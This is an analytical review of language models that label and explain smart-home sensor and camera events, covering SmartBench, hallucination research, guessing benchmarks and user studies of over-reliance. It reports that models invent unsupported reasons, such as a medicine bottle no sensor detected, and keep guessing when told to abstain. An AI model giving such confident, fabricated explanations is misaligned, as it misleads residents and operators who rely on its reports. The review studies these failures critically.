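In one published snapshot, the living room's air conditioner is cooling while its heater is heating. The researchers list both devices. A model's list is scored by dividing the number of devices on both lists by the number on at least one. Naming both devices scores 1, naming only the heater scores 1/2, and naming the heater and the living room curtain scores 1/3.

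The score of 1/2 for naming only the heater seems harsh, because the heater is more likely to be the mistake on a sunny afternoon when it is 27.8 °C outside. Zou and colleagues say that either device could be at fault because they don't know what temperature the resident prefers, yet a model that picks one loses half the marks.

The ten models averaged 0.300 on snapshots. The paper gives an average of 0.221 on sequences, although the ten scores in its results table average 0.244. The best scores were 0.491 for Gemini 3 Pro on snapshots and 0.365 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on sequences.

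Zou and colleagues conclude that the models could not identify the responsible devices for most of the anomalies they detected. The scores don't fully support this, because they also fall when a model lists extra devices. If a tap is the only device at fault and a model lists it with three others, the score is 0.25, although the resident would find the tap on the list.

Missed anomalies probably lower the scores too. The definition covers every anomalous sample, so a model that answers "normal" presumably scores zero for location. If so, dividing each score by the model's recall gives its average on the anomalies it flagged:

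| Model | Snapshots: reported | Divided by recall | Sequences: reported | Divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.491 | 0.58 | 0.347 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.416 | 0.60 | 0.251 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.397 | 0.46 | 0.365 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.232 | 0.46 | 0.247 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.052 | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.17 |

On this reading, GPT-5 was the best at naming devices on snapshots and Claude Sonnet 4 was the best on sequences. Each also had the lowest false positive rate on that kind of data. A typical list of devices from either model was still only about half right.

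### Matching the expected explanation

Zou and colleagues tested the explanations on 200 randomly drawn anomalous samples, half of them snapshots and half sequences. GPT-5 mini compared each model's explanation with a reference explanation from the dataset and rated the match from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the same main cause and the same key evidence, and a 4 meant the same cause with at least one key piece of evidence. A 3 meant partial overlap that missed the main cause or left it unclear, and a 1 meant a contradictory, irrelevant or empty answer. The researchers counted explanations rated 4 or higher as valid.

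On snapshots, 74 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations were valid, compared with 72 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The difference is two snapshots, and chance could easily shift either figure by four points. On sequences, the best average rating was 3.19. A model could get about that average by nearly always scoring 3, with almost no valid explanations, or by scoring 5 on 55 sequences and 1 on the other 45.

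It is also unclear how much of the shortfall came from bad explanations and how much from missed anomalies. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 15 per cent of anomalous snapshots in the main test. If each miss counted as an empty explanation, the model gave a valid reason for about 87 per cent of the anomalies it flagged.

The bigger problem is that GPT-5 mini was not given the sensor data. It was instructed to compare the two texts without using outside knowledge. If a model wrote that somebody had walked through the kitchen when no sensor had detected it, GPT-5 mini could identify the error only if it conflicted with the reference. An explanation that proposed a different cause would get a low rating even if it fitted the data equally well. GPT-5 mini also rated its own explanations and those of GPT-5, which might have favoured OpenAI's models, although Google's were rated highest. Zou and colleagues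 do not report checking its ratings against human ones.

The test also did not score explanations for false alarms. SmartBench requires models to give a reason whenever they flag a sequence, and nearly half of the sequences that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged were normal. Its explanations for those sequences described anomalies that the researchers had not created.

Anomalies are much rarer in a home than in SmartBench, so nearly all of the explanations a resident reads could be for false alarms. A model that explains real anomalies well might still give a plausible reason for every false alarm, and SmartBench's explanation score would not reveal this.

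### The tap and the resident who "had left home"

The reference explanations themselves sometimes go beyond the data. The tap example has three "on" messages between 07:15 and 10:11 and no "off". The household is a single adult who works from home, and the entrance door sensor reports motion at 08:49. According to the reference explanation, the user had possibly left home by then and forgotten the tap.

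According to the household profile, the person works at home, which makes this departure less likely. The motion message does not include a direction, and the published records do not show the door opening or locking. A tap message at 10:11 also fits someone rinsing a cup in the kitchen.

The records do not establish that the tap was running for three hours. If the tap sends a message only when someone turns it on, then someone turned it on three times and the "off" messages in between are missing. If it reports its state at intervals, it was probably on throughout. The reference is based on the second reading and does not mention the first. It also states that "the user" switched off the bathroom light and the heating, which a timer could have done.

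Zou and colleagues add in their commentary that the kitchen's leak sensor showed the tap running continuously. None of the seven published records comes from a leak sensor. The rest of the sequence may include one, since every sequence in SmartBench has at least 20 events, but the reference explanation does not mention a leak sensor.

The answer "The resident went out and forgot the tap" closely matches this reference and would probably get a 5. The answer "The tap sent three 'on' messages and no 'off' message, so it may still be running or some messages may be missing" might get only a 3 for being unclear about the main cause, even though it has better support and would also lead the resident to check the tap.

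This is one example, and the paper does not report how many of its other references include guesses. But a model given solved examples like this one in its prompt could learn to tell a story about the resident.

### Why models fill the gap

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident false statements to the two main stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Arbitrary facts are the hardest because no pattern helps the model work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

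A model's training text doesn't contain the reason one family's back door opened at 02:47. The model can only use what usually follows descriptions of similar events, and people who write about a door opening at night usually go on to explain it.

The second stage of training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In their comparison, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than a similar one that always signals its uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores are training models to guess.

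A little algebra shows how much depends on the penalty. Let p be the probability that a guess is right and c the number of points lost for a wrong answer:

```
expected score of a guess = p - c(1 - p)
a guess beats abstention when p > c / (1 + c)
```

Suppose a model is 40 per cent sure that a resident stepped outside. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, naming the resident earns 0.4 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer loses one point, naming the resident loses 0.2 points on average, so abstaining is better. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the model should name a cause only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. That penalty might suit a message that accuses somebody of breaking in.

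Many developers also train models on people's ratings of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training rewards a confident tone. Even WildBench, a benchmark that gives partial credit for uncertainty, appears to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor made-up details.

A language model can avoid wrong guesses by abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of such errors on every possible input, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only ever wrote "I don't know" would make none, if abstaining does not count as an error. Although that model would be useless, one that abstained only when the data could not support an answer would be very useful. *SHS* also cites evidence that larger models can estimate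 fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. Such a model may therefore have information about its own uncertainty that the resident never sees.

A prompt can leave a model no way to report that something is unusual for an unknown reason. The example prompt for the back door asks for a label, a list of devices and an explanation, which assumes that there is something to explain and that the model can explain it. SmartBench's format makes the same assumptions, so its models cannot report an unknown reason.

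Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the outside world. An explanation that cites "motion in the kitchen at 02:47" would contradict the prompt if the log showed no such motion. "Someone tried to enter" contradicts nothing in the log and might be true, so a program that looked only for contradictions would accept it. Catching it requires checking whether the log supports this cause more than the others.

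### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company calls the following ratio the "hallucination rate":

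```
incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
```

This measure is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get fully right. The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

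| Model | Rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 per cent and scored 48 on the company's index, which subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65 per cent of all questions right and 17 per cent wrong, and mostly abstained on the rest, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, at 58 per cent, but by the same arithmetic it got about 5 per cent wrong, less than a third of Claude's share.

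Some newer models guess more than their predecessors. The guessing rate rose from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4 per cent for Google's Argon to 11 per cent for Carbon. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's general ability did not reliably predict how much it would guess.

These figures come from a different task, in which the models had to recall facts without documents or tools. A sensor classifier has the log in its prompt, so how often a model guesses on this test may not predict how often it invents explanations for sensor events. The test does show that several leading models often guess even when told not to, so an instruction such as "do not speculate" can't be relied on without testing.

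Kalai and colleagues thought that changing the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty would do more good than adding tests of hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a modest step in that direction. The company's overall index now gives a weight of 5 per cent to avoiding guesses made under uncertainty, but 10 per cent to the share of correct answers on the same questions.

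### Whether the stated reason was the real one

SmartBench's explanation score cannot measure faithfulness, because the judge is given only the finished text. The experiments on ADL-LLM, the activity classifier from Civitarese and colleagues, come closer to measuring it, although they had another purpose. ADL-LLM's scores barely changed when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the written reasoning seems to have had little effect on the labels, unless it corrected some and made about as many others wrong.

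The meal example from the same study is more encouraging, though it is only one case. Adding the list of monitored appliances changed the model's label, and the new explanation relied on the added information, as a faithful explanation should.

The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. The back door prompt puts the label before the explanation, so the model has already written "anomaly" when it writes "no motion followed in the kitchen", and that sentence cannot have influenced the label. If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning may have included the kitchen, but the explanation field is still a separate text written afterwards. Putting the explanation first would allow it to influence the label but would not guarantee that it did.

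Explanations calculated from the classifier itself, rather than written by a language model, can also seem to contradict the classifier's answer. *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (Ramkumar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of calculating them on a random forest trained to recognise attacks on smart-home devices. One method, LIME, makes small changes to an input and estimates how much each feature pushed the classifier towards its answer. For a flood attack involving an Amazon smart speaker, the forest correctly classified the traffic as an attack, but most of the ten features that LIME ranked highest pointed towards normal traffic. The researchers suggest that the features interact in complex ways, or that many small contributions outweighed the large ones.

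Even when LIME's explanation was broadly correct, it was a ranked list of features such as the time between packets. Such a list may help an engineer see what the classifier was using, but it would not tell a resident what had happened.

### Explanations derived from a formal model of the home

Ramkumar and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation. They describe a smart home as a logic program that lists the devices, the possible kinds of communication and seven security requirements. One requirement is that devices do not communicate with known malicious addresses. The program works on network traffic and has no door or motion events.

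An anomaly detector learns each device's normal traffic and flags departures from it. Software turns each flagged exchange into a logical statement that records the sender, the receiver, the hour, the protocol and whether the rate of traffic was normal. A solver checks whether that statement is compatible with the description of the home. If it is, the answer is "not a security anomaly". If not, the program removes one requirement at a time and checks again. If removing a requirement resolves the contradiction, the exchange violated that requirement.

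Diagnosing a flagged exchange by finding the rule it breaks is a form of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Anyone can run the same check and confirm that the recorded facts break the stated rule, which is not possible with a language model's explanation. The explanation is also faithful to the diagnosis, because the program used the broken rule to reach it. However, it does not explain why the anomaly detector flagged the exchange.

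However, the program goes on to name a type of attack, and here the support can fail. In one example, a homeowner has set a rule that nobody should use the smart speaker between 23:00 and 04:00. The program receives this statement:

```
communicate(smart_speaker, trusted_app_server, 23, https, within_limit)
```

The speaker contacted a trusted server at a normal rate during the hour after 23:00. The program correctly reports the broken rule, then adds the diagnosis "Vulnerability/Malware". Ramkumar and colleagues had in mind an attack that uses commands too high-pitched for people to hear, and they write that the owner can learn of an unauthorised user from the diagnosis. But a resident who asks for a song at 23:10 would produce the same statement. The diagnosis comes from a table that the researchers wrote in advance, with an attack type for each rule. The logic does not rule out an innocent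 cause.

Across 18 combinations of attack and device, F1 scores for the diagnosis ranged from 0.12 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a flood attack on a camera whose ordinary video stream looked much like a flood. The program scored 0.51 on another attack because each record showed a single sender, so it diagnosed an attack from one machine when the expected answer was an attack from many.

The high scores also depended on facts that the researchers added by hand using the attack labels, such as whether an address was malicious or a device had gone offline. The datasets do not record whether a flood took its target offline, so the researchers assumed that every flood did. They argue that a real system could easily observe such facts, for instance by sending the device a test message, but the experiment did not test this. For one attack, in which someone uploads a harmful file, they could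 not identify a malicious address, and the F1 score was only 0.21.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If an event breaks two requirements, removing only one of them leaves a contradiction, so the program finds no diagnosis. Ramkumar and colleagues suggest that an engineer could then take over, which is easier to arrange for a company's network than for a family home.

A similar program for the back door might include the rule that the door stays shut from 23:00 to 06:30. After the 02:47 event, it could report that the sensor recorded an opening and show which rule this broke. A language model could turn that report into a readable sentence, and software could compare the sentence with the rule. The program would mention a burglar only if someone had written a rule that an opening at night means a burglary.

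## Studies of how people respond to the explanations

A resident who reads "someone may have tried to enter" has to decide whether to believe it, often using only the message and their own knowledge of the house. People asked to rate such messages like being given a reason, but few studies have tested whether the reason helps anyone notice a wrong label. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with suspicious emails. When an AI system wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the email as analysts working alone.

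### One model that decides and one that only writes

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting explanations from GPT-4o. The team includes the researchers who developed ADL-LLM, and the task is again to identify household activities, not anomalies.

In the first design, LLMe2e, a single model labels the activity and writes a short explanation for a non-expert. It otherwise works much like ADL-LLM, except that the prompt lists the sensor states with their start and end times instead of describing them in sentences.

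The second design, LLMExplainer, uses DeXAR, a neural network trained on labelled data, to choose the activity label and identify the sensor states that most influenced that choice. The language model then receives only the label and those states, and turns them into a paragraph. DeXAR can also produce explanations without a language model, by putting the same states into fixed sentence templates.

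Both prompts tell the model: "do not add inferences that are not directly supported by data".

The researchers used the UCI ADL and MARBLE recordings again. These are the F1 scores on the 30 per cent of each dataset that they kept for testing:

| Dataset | DeXAR, trained | LLMe2e, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| UCI ADL, Home A | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| UCI ADL, Home B | 0.72 | 0.75 |

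LLMe2e did about as well as the trained network in the two UCI homes. It was much worse at recognising someone setting the table in MARBLE (0.23 against 0.60), but it found some of the snacking in Home A, where DeXAR found none.

Fiori and colleagues also conclude that LLMe2e is about as accurate as ADL-LLM, even though it also writes explanations. However, they use the ADL-LLM scores that Civitarese and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5, an older model. With GPT-4o, ADL-LLM had scored 0.84 on MARBLE, four points more than LLMe2e. Writing explanations may therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat, or the model may classify lists of states less accurately than ADL-LLM's sentences.

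Running LLMe2e continuously on MARBLE's overlapping 16-second windows would have cost about $230 a day at the prices of the time.

### What people rated

The researchers recruited 366 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find out which explanations people preferred. They used attention checks to exclude about a third. Of the remaining 247, 123 rated explanations from MARBLE and 124 rated those from Home B. For each activity, participants read the label and three explanations of the same window, then scored each explanation from 1 to 5.

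LLMExplainer got the highest ratings on both datasets, with LLMe2e slightly behind and DeXAR's templates last. The paper shows the ratings as box plots and does not give averages. LLMExplainer and the templates used the same sensor states, so the difference in their ratings came from how the explanations were written.

Every label in the surveys was correct. The published sample question includes the label and the explanations but no sensor data. Participants could judge whether an explanation sounded reasonable, but they could not check it against the sensor data.

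*Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann, 2025) tested messages closer to a security alert. GPT-4o wrote 60 notifications based on alerts from a network-monitoring program, and 130 people rated 30 each on a seven-point scale. Messages of intermediate difficulty were rated highest, whatever the reader's technical skill. People rated their likelihood of acting on these messages at 4.34 on average, compared with 3.81 for expert-level messages and 3.62 for beginner-level ones.

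One of these notifications reports a possible problem with an Amazon smart speaker and tells the owner to restart it, install updates and change the Wi-Fi password. It does not mention what the monitoring program detected, so the owner cannot judge whether the alert is right. Jüttner and colleagues assumed that the alerts were reasonably accurate and left false ones to future work. They also asked how trustworthy the messages seemed, but omitted the results because they were not statistically significant. In homes where most alerts are false, a more motivating message would lead more people to change their passwords unnecessarily.

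Interest in such explanations predates current language models. In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) asked 144 people to imagine caring remotely for Pat, who has dementia. For each of Pat's activities, participants saw a bare label ("The activity is 'bathing'") and four explanations. Software had built the explanations from templates, using different methods to find the sensor events that mattered most.

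Participants preferred an explanation to the bare label 84.3 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have given 80 per cent, because four of the five statements they chose from were explanations. They also rated the bare label as a worse justification than every kind of explanation, which is better evidence that people want reasons.

Compared with the label alone, explanations from two methods, SHAP and Anchors, made participants more confident that the home could track Pat's activity. Explanations from two versions of a third method, LIME, made them less likely to agree that the label was correct. One LIME explanation attributed the label "cooking" to a high temperature near the kitchen and, five minutes later, a moderate temperature near the bathroom.

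All of these labels were correct too, so the LIME explanations led people to doubt a system that was right. Participants seem to have judged the label partly by how sensible the reason sounded. Judging labels this way would not reliably protect people from wrong ones, because a language model can write a sensible-sounding reason for almost any label.

### Good reasons for wrong labels

This is the basis of the warning from Fiori and colleagues about over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. They illustrate it with three windows that DeXAR mislabelled. In one, the person was watching television:

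| Source of the text | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeXAR's template | Taking medicines | Repeated hand gestures; presence in the dining room |
| LLMExplainer | Taking medicines | The person was probably handling something "such as a medicine bottle or a pill", in a room where people often take medicines |
| LLMe2e | Preparing cold meal | The person moved from the kitchen to the dining room while moving their hands, which suggests preparing food |

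The language model added a medicine bottle that no sensor detected, despite the instruction not to add unsupported inferences. The bottle makes the evidence appear to fit the label. The template presents the same evidence without the bottle, so a reader can see how weak it is, since people move their hands in dining rooms for many reasons.

In another window of sensor data, somebody was preparing a hot meal. DeXAR's template explanation was that the person was taking medicines because they were on the living room couch with the television on, which makes little sense. LLMExplainer's explanation added the justification that a television often means a relaxed setting in which someone might take their medicines.

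According to the researchers, LLMe2e's explanations for wrong labels were always shorter than LLMExplainer's and looked less convincing. This is an advantage because a weak explanation gives the reader a chance to notice the mistake. They think the explanations differ because LLMe2e receives the whole window and helps choose the label, whereas LLMExplainer has to justify another program's choice using a few selected facts.

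Their examples support this only in part. For the hot meal, LLMe2e answered "watching TV" because the person was sitting in the living room with the television on. That is also wrong, but most readers would believe it. In the third window, LLMe2e chose the correct label, so its explanation there doesn't show how it explains a mistake.

No participant rated any of these texts. The surveys measured which explanations people preferred when the label was right. The claim that fluent explanations make people trust wrong labels is plausible, but it is based on examples. Testing it would require showing people wrong labels and recording how often they accept them.

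The paper may contain another unsupported explanation that it does not point out. In the example that introduces LLMExplainer, the input contains only two facts, that the stove was on and that somebody was in the kitchen. The published output begins with about six seconds of hand movements, which are not in that input. The paper may simply show the wrong input, since a similar example elsewhere in it does include hand movements.

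### Analysts who see a wrong verdict

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested what people do when the AI is wrong. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 real emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a short justification. A control group of 52 worked without AI. The third group also had no AI verdicts, but saw its emails in the order the agent chose.

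The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave each analyst in the first group two false verdicts, "not malicious" on a malicious email and "malicious" on a harmless one, each with a justification that suited the email. Bono told these analysts that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The table shows how often the analysts' own answers matched the agent's verdict, which the control group never saw.

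| Agent's verdict | Match, with AI | Match, control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the two differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. Analysts accepted these verdicts more readily, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. They did so even though the scoring, which affected their pay, gave four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

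The AI still helped overall. Based on these rates, analysts with AI wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of harmless emails, compared with 36 per cent in the control group, and both groups caught about four in five malicious ones. With AI, however, the misses were concentrated on the email that the agent had also missed, where a human check would have been most useful. A person who tends to agree with the classifier is not an independent second detector, so their check does less to make an alert, or the lack of one, more reliable.

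Analysts saw the verdict and could also read the justification, so the trial doesn't show how much the justification contributed to the effect. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the AI group received them in a different order from the control group, with the wrongly cleared email always after the first five. Comparing the AI group with the third group would have separated out the effect of order, but the published comparison of these errors uses the control group.

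Bono concludes instead that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with its decision anyway. Home alarms already work this way because they send no message about events they classify as normal. The trial is more relevant to a resident who hears a noise and asks an assistant about it, or to an operator at a monitoring company. If the model answers that somebody probably let the dog out, either person may stop looking.

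### Experts who can read the rule

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that participants were much less willing to accept a model's work. Ten people with security experience judged rules for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of known attacks. DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from early 2025, had written the rules, and the researchers had already removed those with obvious errors.

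Only 37.5 per cent of the judgements were positive. In more than 70 per cent of cases, participants said they would not use a rule as it was. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in a system that deploys its own rules at 2.0 on average, and the need to keep a person involved at 4.3. They rated the model's explanations at about 3 for helping them understand the rules.

They objected that several rules were so general that ordinary traffic would set them off. One rule checked for file-sharing traffic, but its alert message described an attempt to guess passwords for a remote login service. An expert can find the mismatch by reading the rule, but a resident would see only the alert message.

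The four participants with at least three years' experience were harsher than the rest, giving 11 negative judgements out of 16 with high confidence. As the networks became more complicated, the less experienced participants found fewer faults. Sixty per cent of participants thought the last rule was correct. The study had no independent answer key, so the rule may have been better or the participants may have missed its problems.

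The study had ten participants, too few for precise percentages, and four of them had only one year's experience. The researchers contacted 137 people, and those who replied may have had stronger opinions than most. Newer models would probably write better rules.

These experts could inspect a rule and were asked to find its flaws. Bono's analysts worked quickly with a system that was usually right, which is closer to everyday use. People's stated views on trusting AI may also differ from how they act. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than made-up answers, but many were still keen to adopt language models because of competitive pressure.

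### Showing uncertainty or evidence

One possible remedy is to tell people how sure the model is. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people checking factual claims. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a percentage showing how certain the model was, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

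People used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who read about the model's uncertainty used 32 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39 per cent for those who read an ordinary explanation, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant effect. The model's certainty percentage may have been more useful. People used 63 per cent of verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty, although the researchers did not vary whether participants saw the percentage.

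The effect of a warning also depends on its form. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. A more structured display, which showed uncertainty at the level of relations, led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

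The case for showing evidence is somewhat stronger. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues put the source documents on the same screen as the verdict, and 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links.

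Participants with a written explanation opened all the documents provided as evidence 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those without one. But those without an explanation were not noticeably better at rejecting wrong verdicts. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment didn't test how people would do without them.

The evidence for the back door is two lines of a log and a motion sensor that detected no motion, and it would all fit in a notification. A resident may also know something that the classifier doesn't, such as who went out to look for the cat. Evidence of this kind is easier to check than two documents about wind turbines, but none of these studies tested it with alerts from a home.

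Fiori and colleagues suggest other remedies that would apply before anyone sees the message. LLMExplainer could receive the full window instead of a few selected states, and a second model could check each stated reason against the data. They also suggest removing windows in which a person is moving from one activity to another, because the classifier has to choose an activity even when none is taking place. They did not test these changes, though their examples show that a stricter prompt is not enough.

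Another possibility is to show what would have changed the label. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 students classify simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Written reason only | 71% | 16.7 s |
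| What would change the answer | 78% | 21.2 s |
| Confidence display with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s |

The last two did not differ significantly, but both did better than a confidence display or a written reason alone. People read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions, and no group worked without an explanation. Rajhans describes the results as preliminary.

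For the back-door alert, an explanation of the third kind might read, "This alert would not have appeared if the door had opened at 14:47." A resident could see from this that the alert depended on the time and not on any sign of forced entry. Software would have to rerun the classifier with the time changed to confirm that the explanation was true, as in a test of faithfulness.

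## Reports from AI alerts in people's homes

In October 2025, Google began offering subscribers alerts from Nest cameras and doorbells in which its Gemini models describe what happened. Reviewers who tried the service at home got many accurate descriptions, but one alert described a dog in a family room as a deer. Their accounts illustrate everyday use of such alerts, but they are few and anecdotal, and mostly concern video.

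### What is in use in late 2026

Google complained in its launch post, *Gemini for Home*, that smart cameras sent "a constant stream of low-context alerts" such as "person detected". In the new service, a model writes a short and a long description of each recorded event, and the short one appears in the notification, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. A phone may first show "Person seen" and then update it to "Person rides bike outside". Subscribers also get a summary of the day each evening, called a Home Brief, and can search past events by typing a question. The features are available in 20 countries.

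The dates for most of the features come from Google's release notes (Google, 2026). Google writes these notes with Gemini's help and warns that they may need corrections.

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2024 | Video search using Gemini's descriptions, in public preview |
| October 2025 | Descriptions in alerts, Home Brief and a wider release of video search, in early access |
| 27 May 2026 | Automations that start when a camera detects an event the user has described |
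| 2 June 2026 | Pet names in descriptions |
| By July 2026 | Sounds in descriptions |
| 4 November 2026 | Extension to AT&T's monitored security service |

Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reported the sound descriptions as new on 17 November, but Droid Life had already reprinted the notes for version 4.20 of Google's app, which announced them. The supported sounds include breaking glass, screaming and gunshots. The camera describes a sound only if something else, such as a person or a moving car, has already triggered a recording. If a window breaks out of view and nothing moves in front of the camera, the owner gets no description. The description "glass breaking" also doesn't identify the cause, so it would be just as accurate for a dropped drinking glass as for a break-in.

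AT&T's Connected Life service brings these descriptions closest to a security role. It launched in December 2025 with Nest devices, a cellular backup connection and professional monitoring by the alarm company Abode, according to Android Authority's *AT&T's new security system is a Google Nest bundle* (2025). *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform* (Chen, 2026) reports Google's announcement that customers would also get Gemini's descriptions, Home Brief and video search. Chen does not say whether Abode's operators will see the descriptions. If they do, an operator who reads "person leaving package" may decide not to call anyone.

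Morgan (2026), in *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*, reports that Arlo, another camera maker, planned to release a feature called Threat Assessment in October 2026, along with one that summarises footage. To recognise a break-in, a program has to draw a conclusion about security, whereas Google's published examples mostly describe only what the camera can see.

These products offer only indirect evidence, by analogy, about how models read door and motion logs. Google's app works with such sensors, and Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists open windows, water leaks and smoke among the events that can start an automation. But the sensor's reading starts the automation, so no model has to interpret it. A sensor log also names the device and its state, so a model reading it cannot make a visual error such as mistaking a dog for a deer.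 The daily summary, Home Brief, is a closer comparison. Google doesn't explain how its software writes the summary, but if it works from the event descriptions, its input is a list of timestamped lines of text, much like a sensor log.

### Warnings in the small print

Google warns on its automations help page that a camera's ability to detect faces, people, packages and animals "may not always be reliable", and that lighting, weather and the camera's position affect it. Google gives a stronger warning about the newer automations, which start from events that users describe in their own words. Weatherbed, in *Gemini for Google Home can now use your cameras to trigger automations*, quotes Google's advice not to use them for "instant alerts, time-sensitive situations, or security and safety purposes", partly because the camera needs a moment to process its footage. On another help page, Google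 describes automations in general as "for convenience only".

These warnings cover automations, not the written descriptions, so they don't directly contradict the AT&T deal. But a security service now gets its text from the same kind of camera analysis that Google considers unsuitable for triggering a security response.

Automations also act on wrong descriptions. Most of the actions on Google's list would do little harm if a camera mistook a cat for a raccoon. The list includes locking a door and arming an alarm, and it has no actions for unlocking or disarming them. But it also includes switching off a camera, which could leave the household without a recording it needed.

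Google advises users writing these triggers to describe only things the camera can clearly see, and to use general words such as "person" unless they have turned on face recognition. This advice is sensible for any classifier. A user following it would write "person at back door" rather than "burglar at back door".

### What reviewers saw

9to5Google published one of the more detailed accounts in November 2025, after its reviewer had used the service for about two weeks. The descriptions were sometimes impressively specific, and correctly identified the make and model of both family cars. Others were wrong:

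| What happened | What the descriptions reported |
|---|---|
| The reviewer cooked chicken | Cooking chicken |
| He had unloaded a disc golf cart from the car | Loading a bicycle into the car |
| His wife took the rubbish out | Placing a package on the porch |
| He used a leaf blower | Using a leaf blower, then a rake |
| A blue car was in view | Sometimes a blue car, sometimes a grey one |

The reviewer considered most of these mistakes minor, and for a household diary they are. The mistake about the rubbish is the most instructive. The model recognised a person carrying something near the door but inferred the wrong purpose, describing someone who was taking an object away as delivering it. The same mistake about a thief would turn a theft into a delivery in the description.

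Mistakes like this also affect the search feature, which finds events by their descriptions. A search for recent deliveries might return an event about the rubbish, and an event with the wrong description might not appear.

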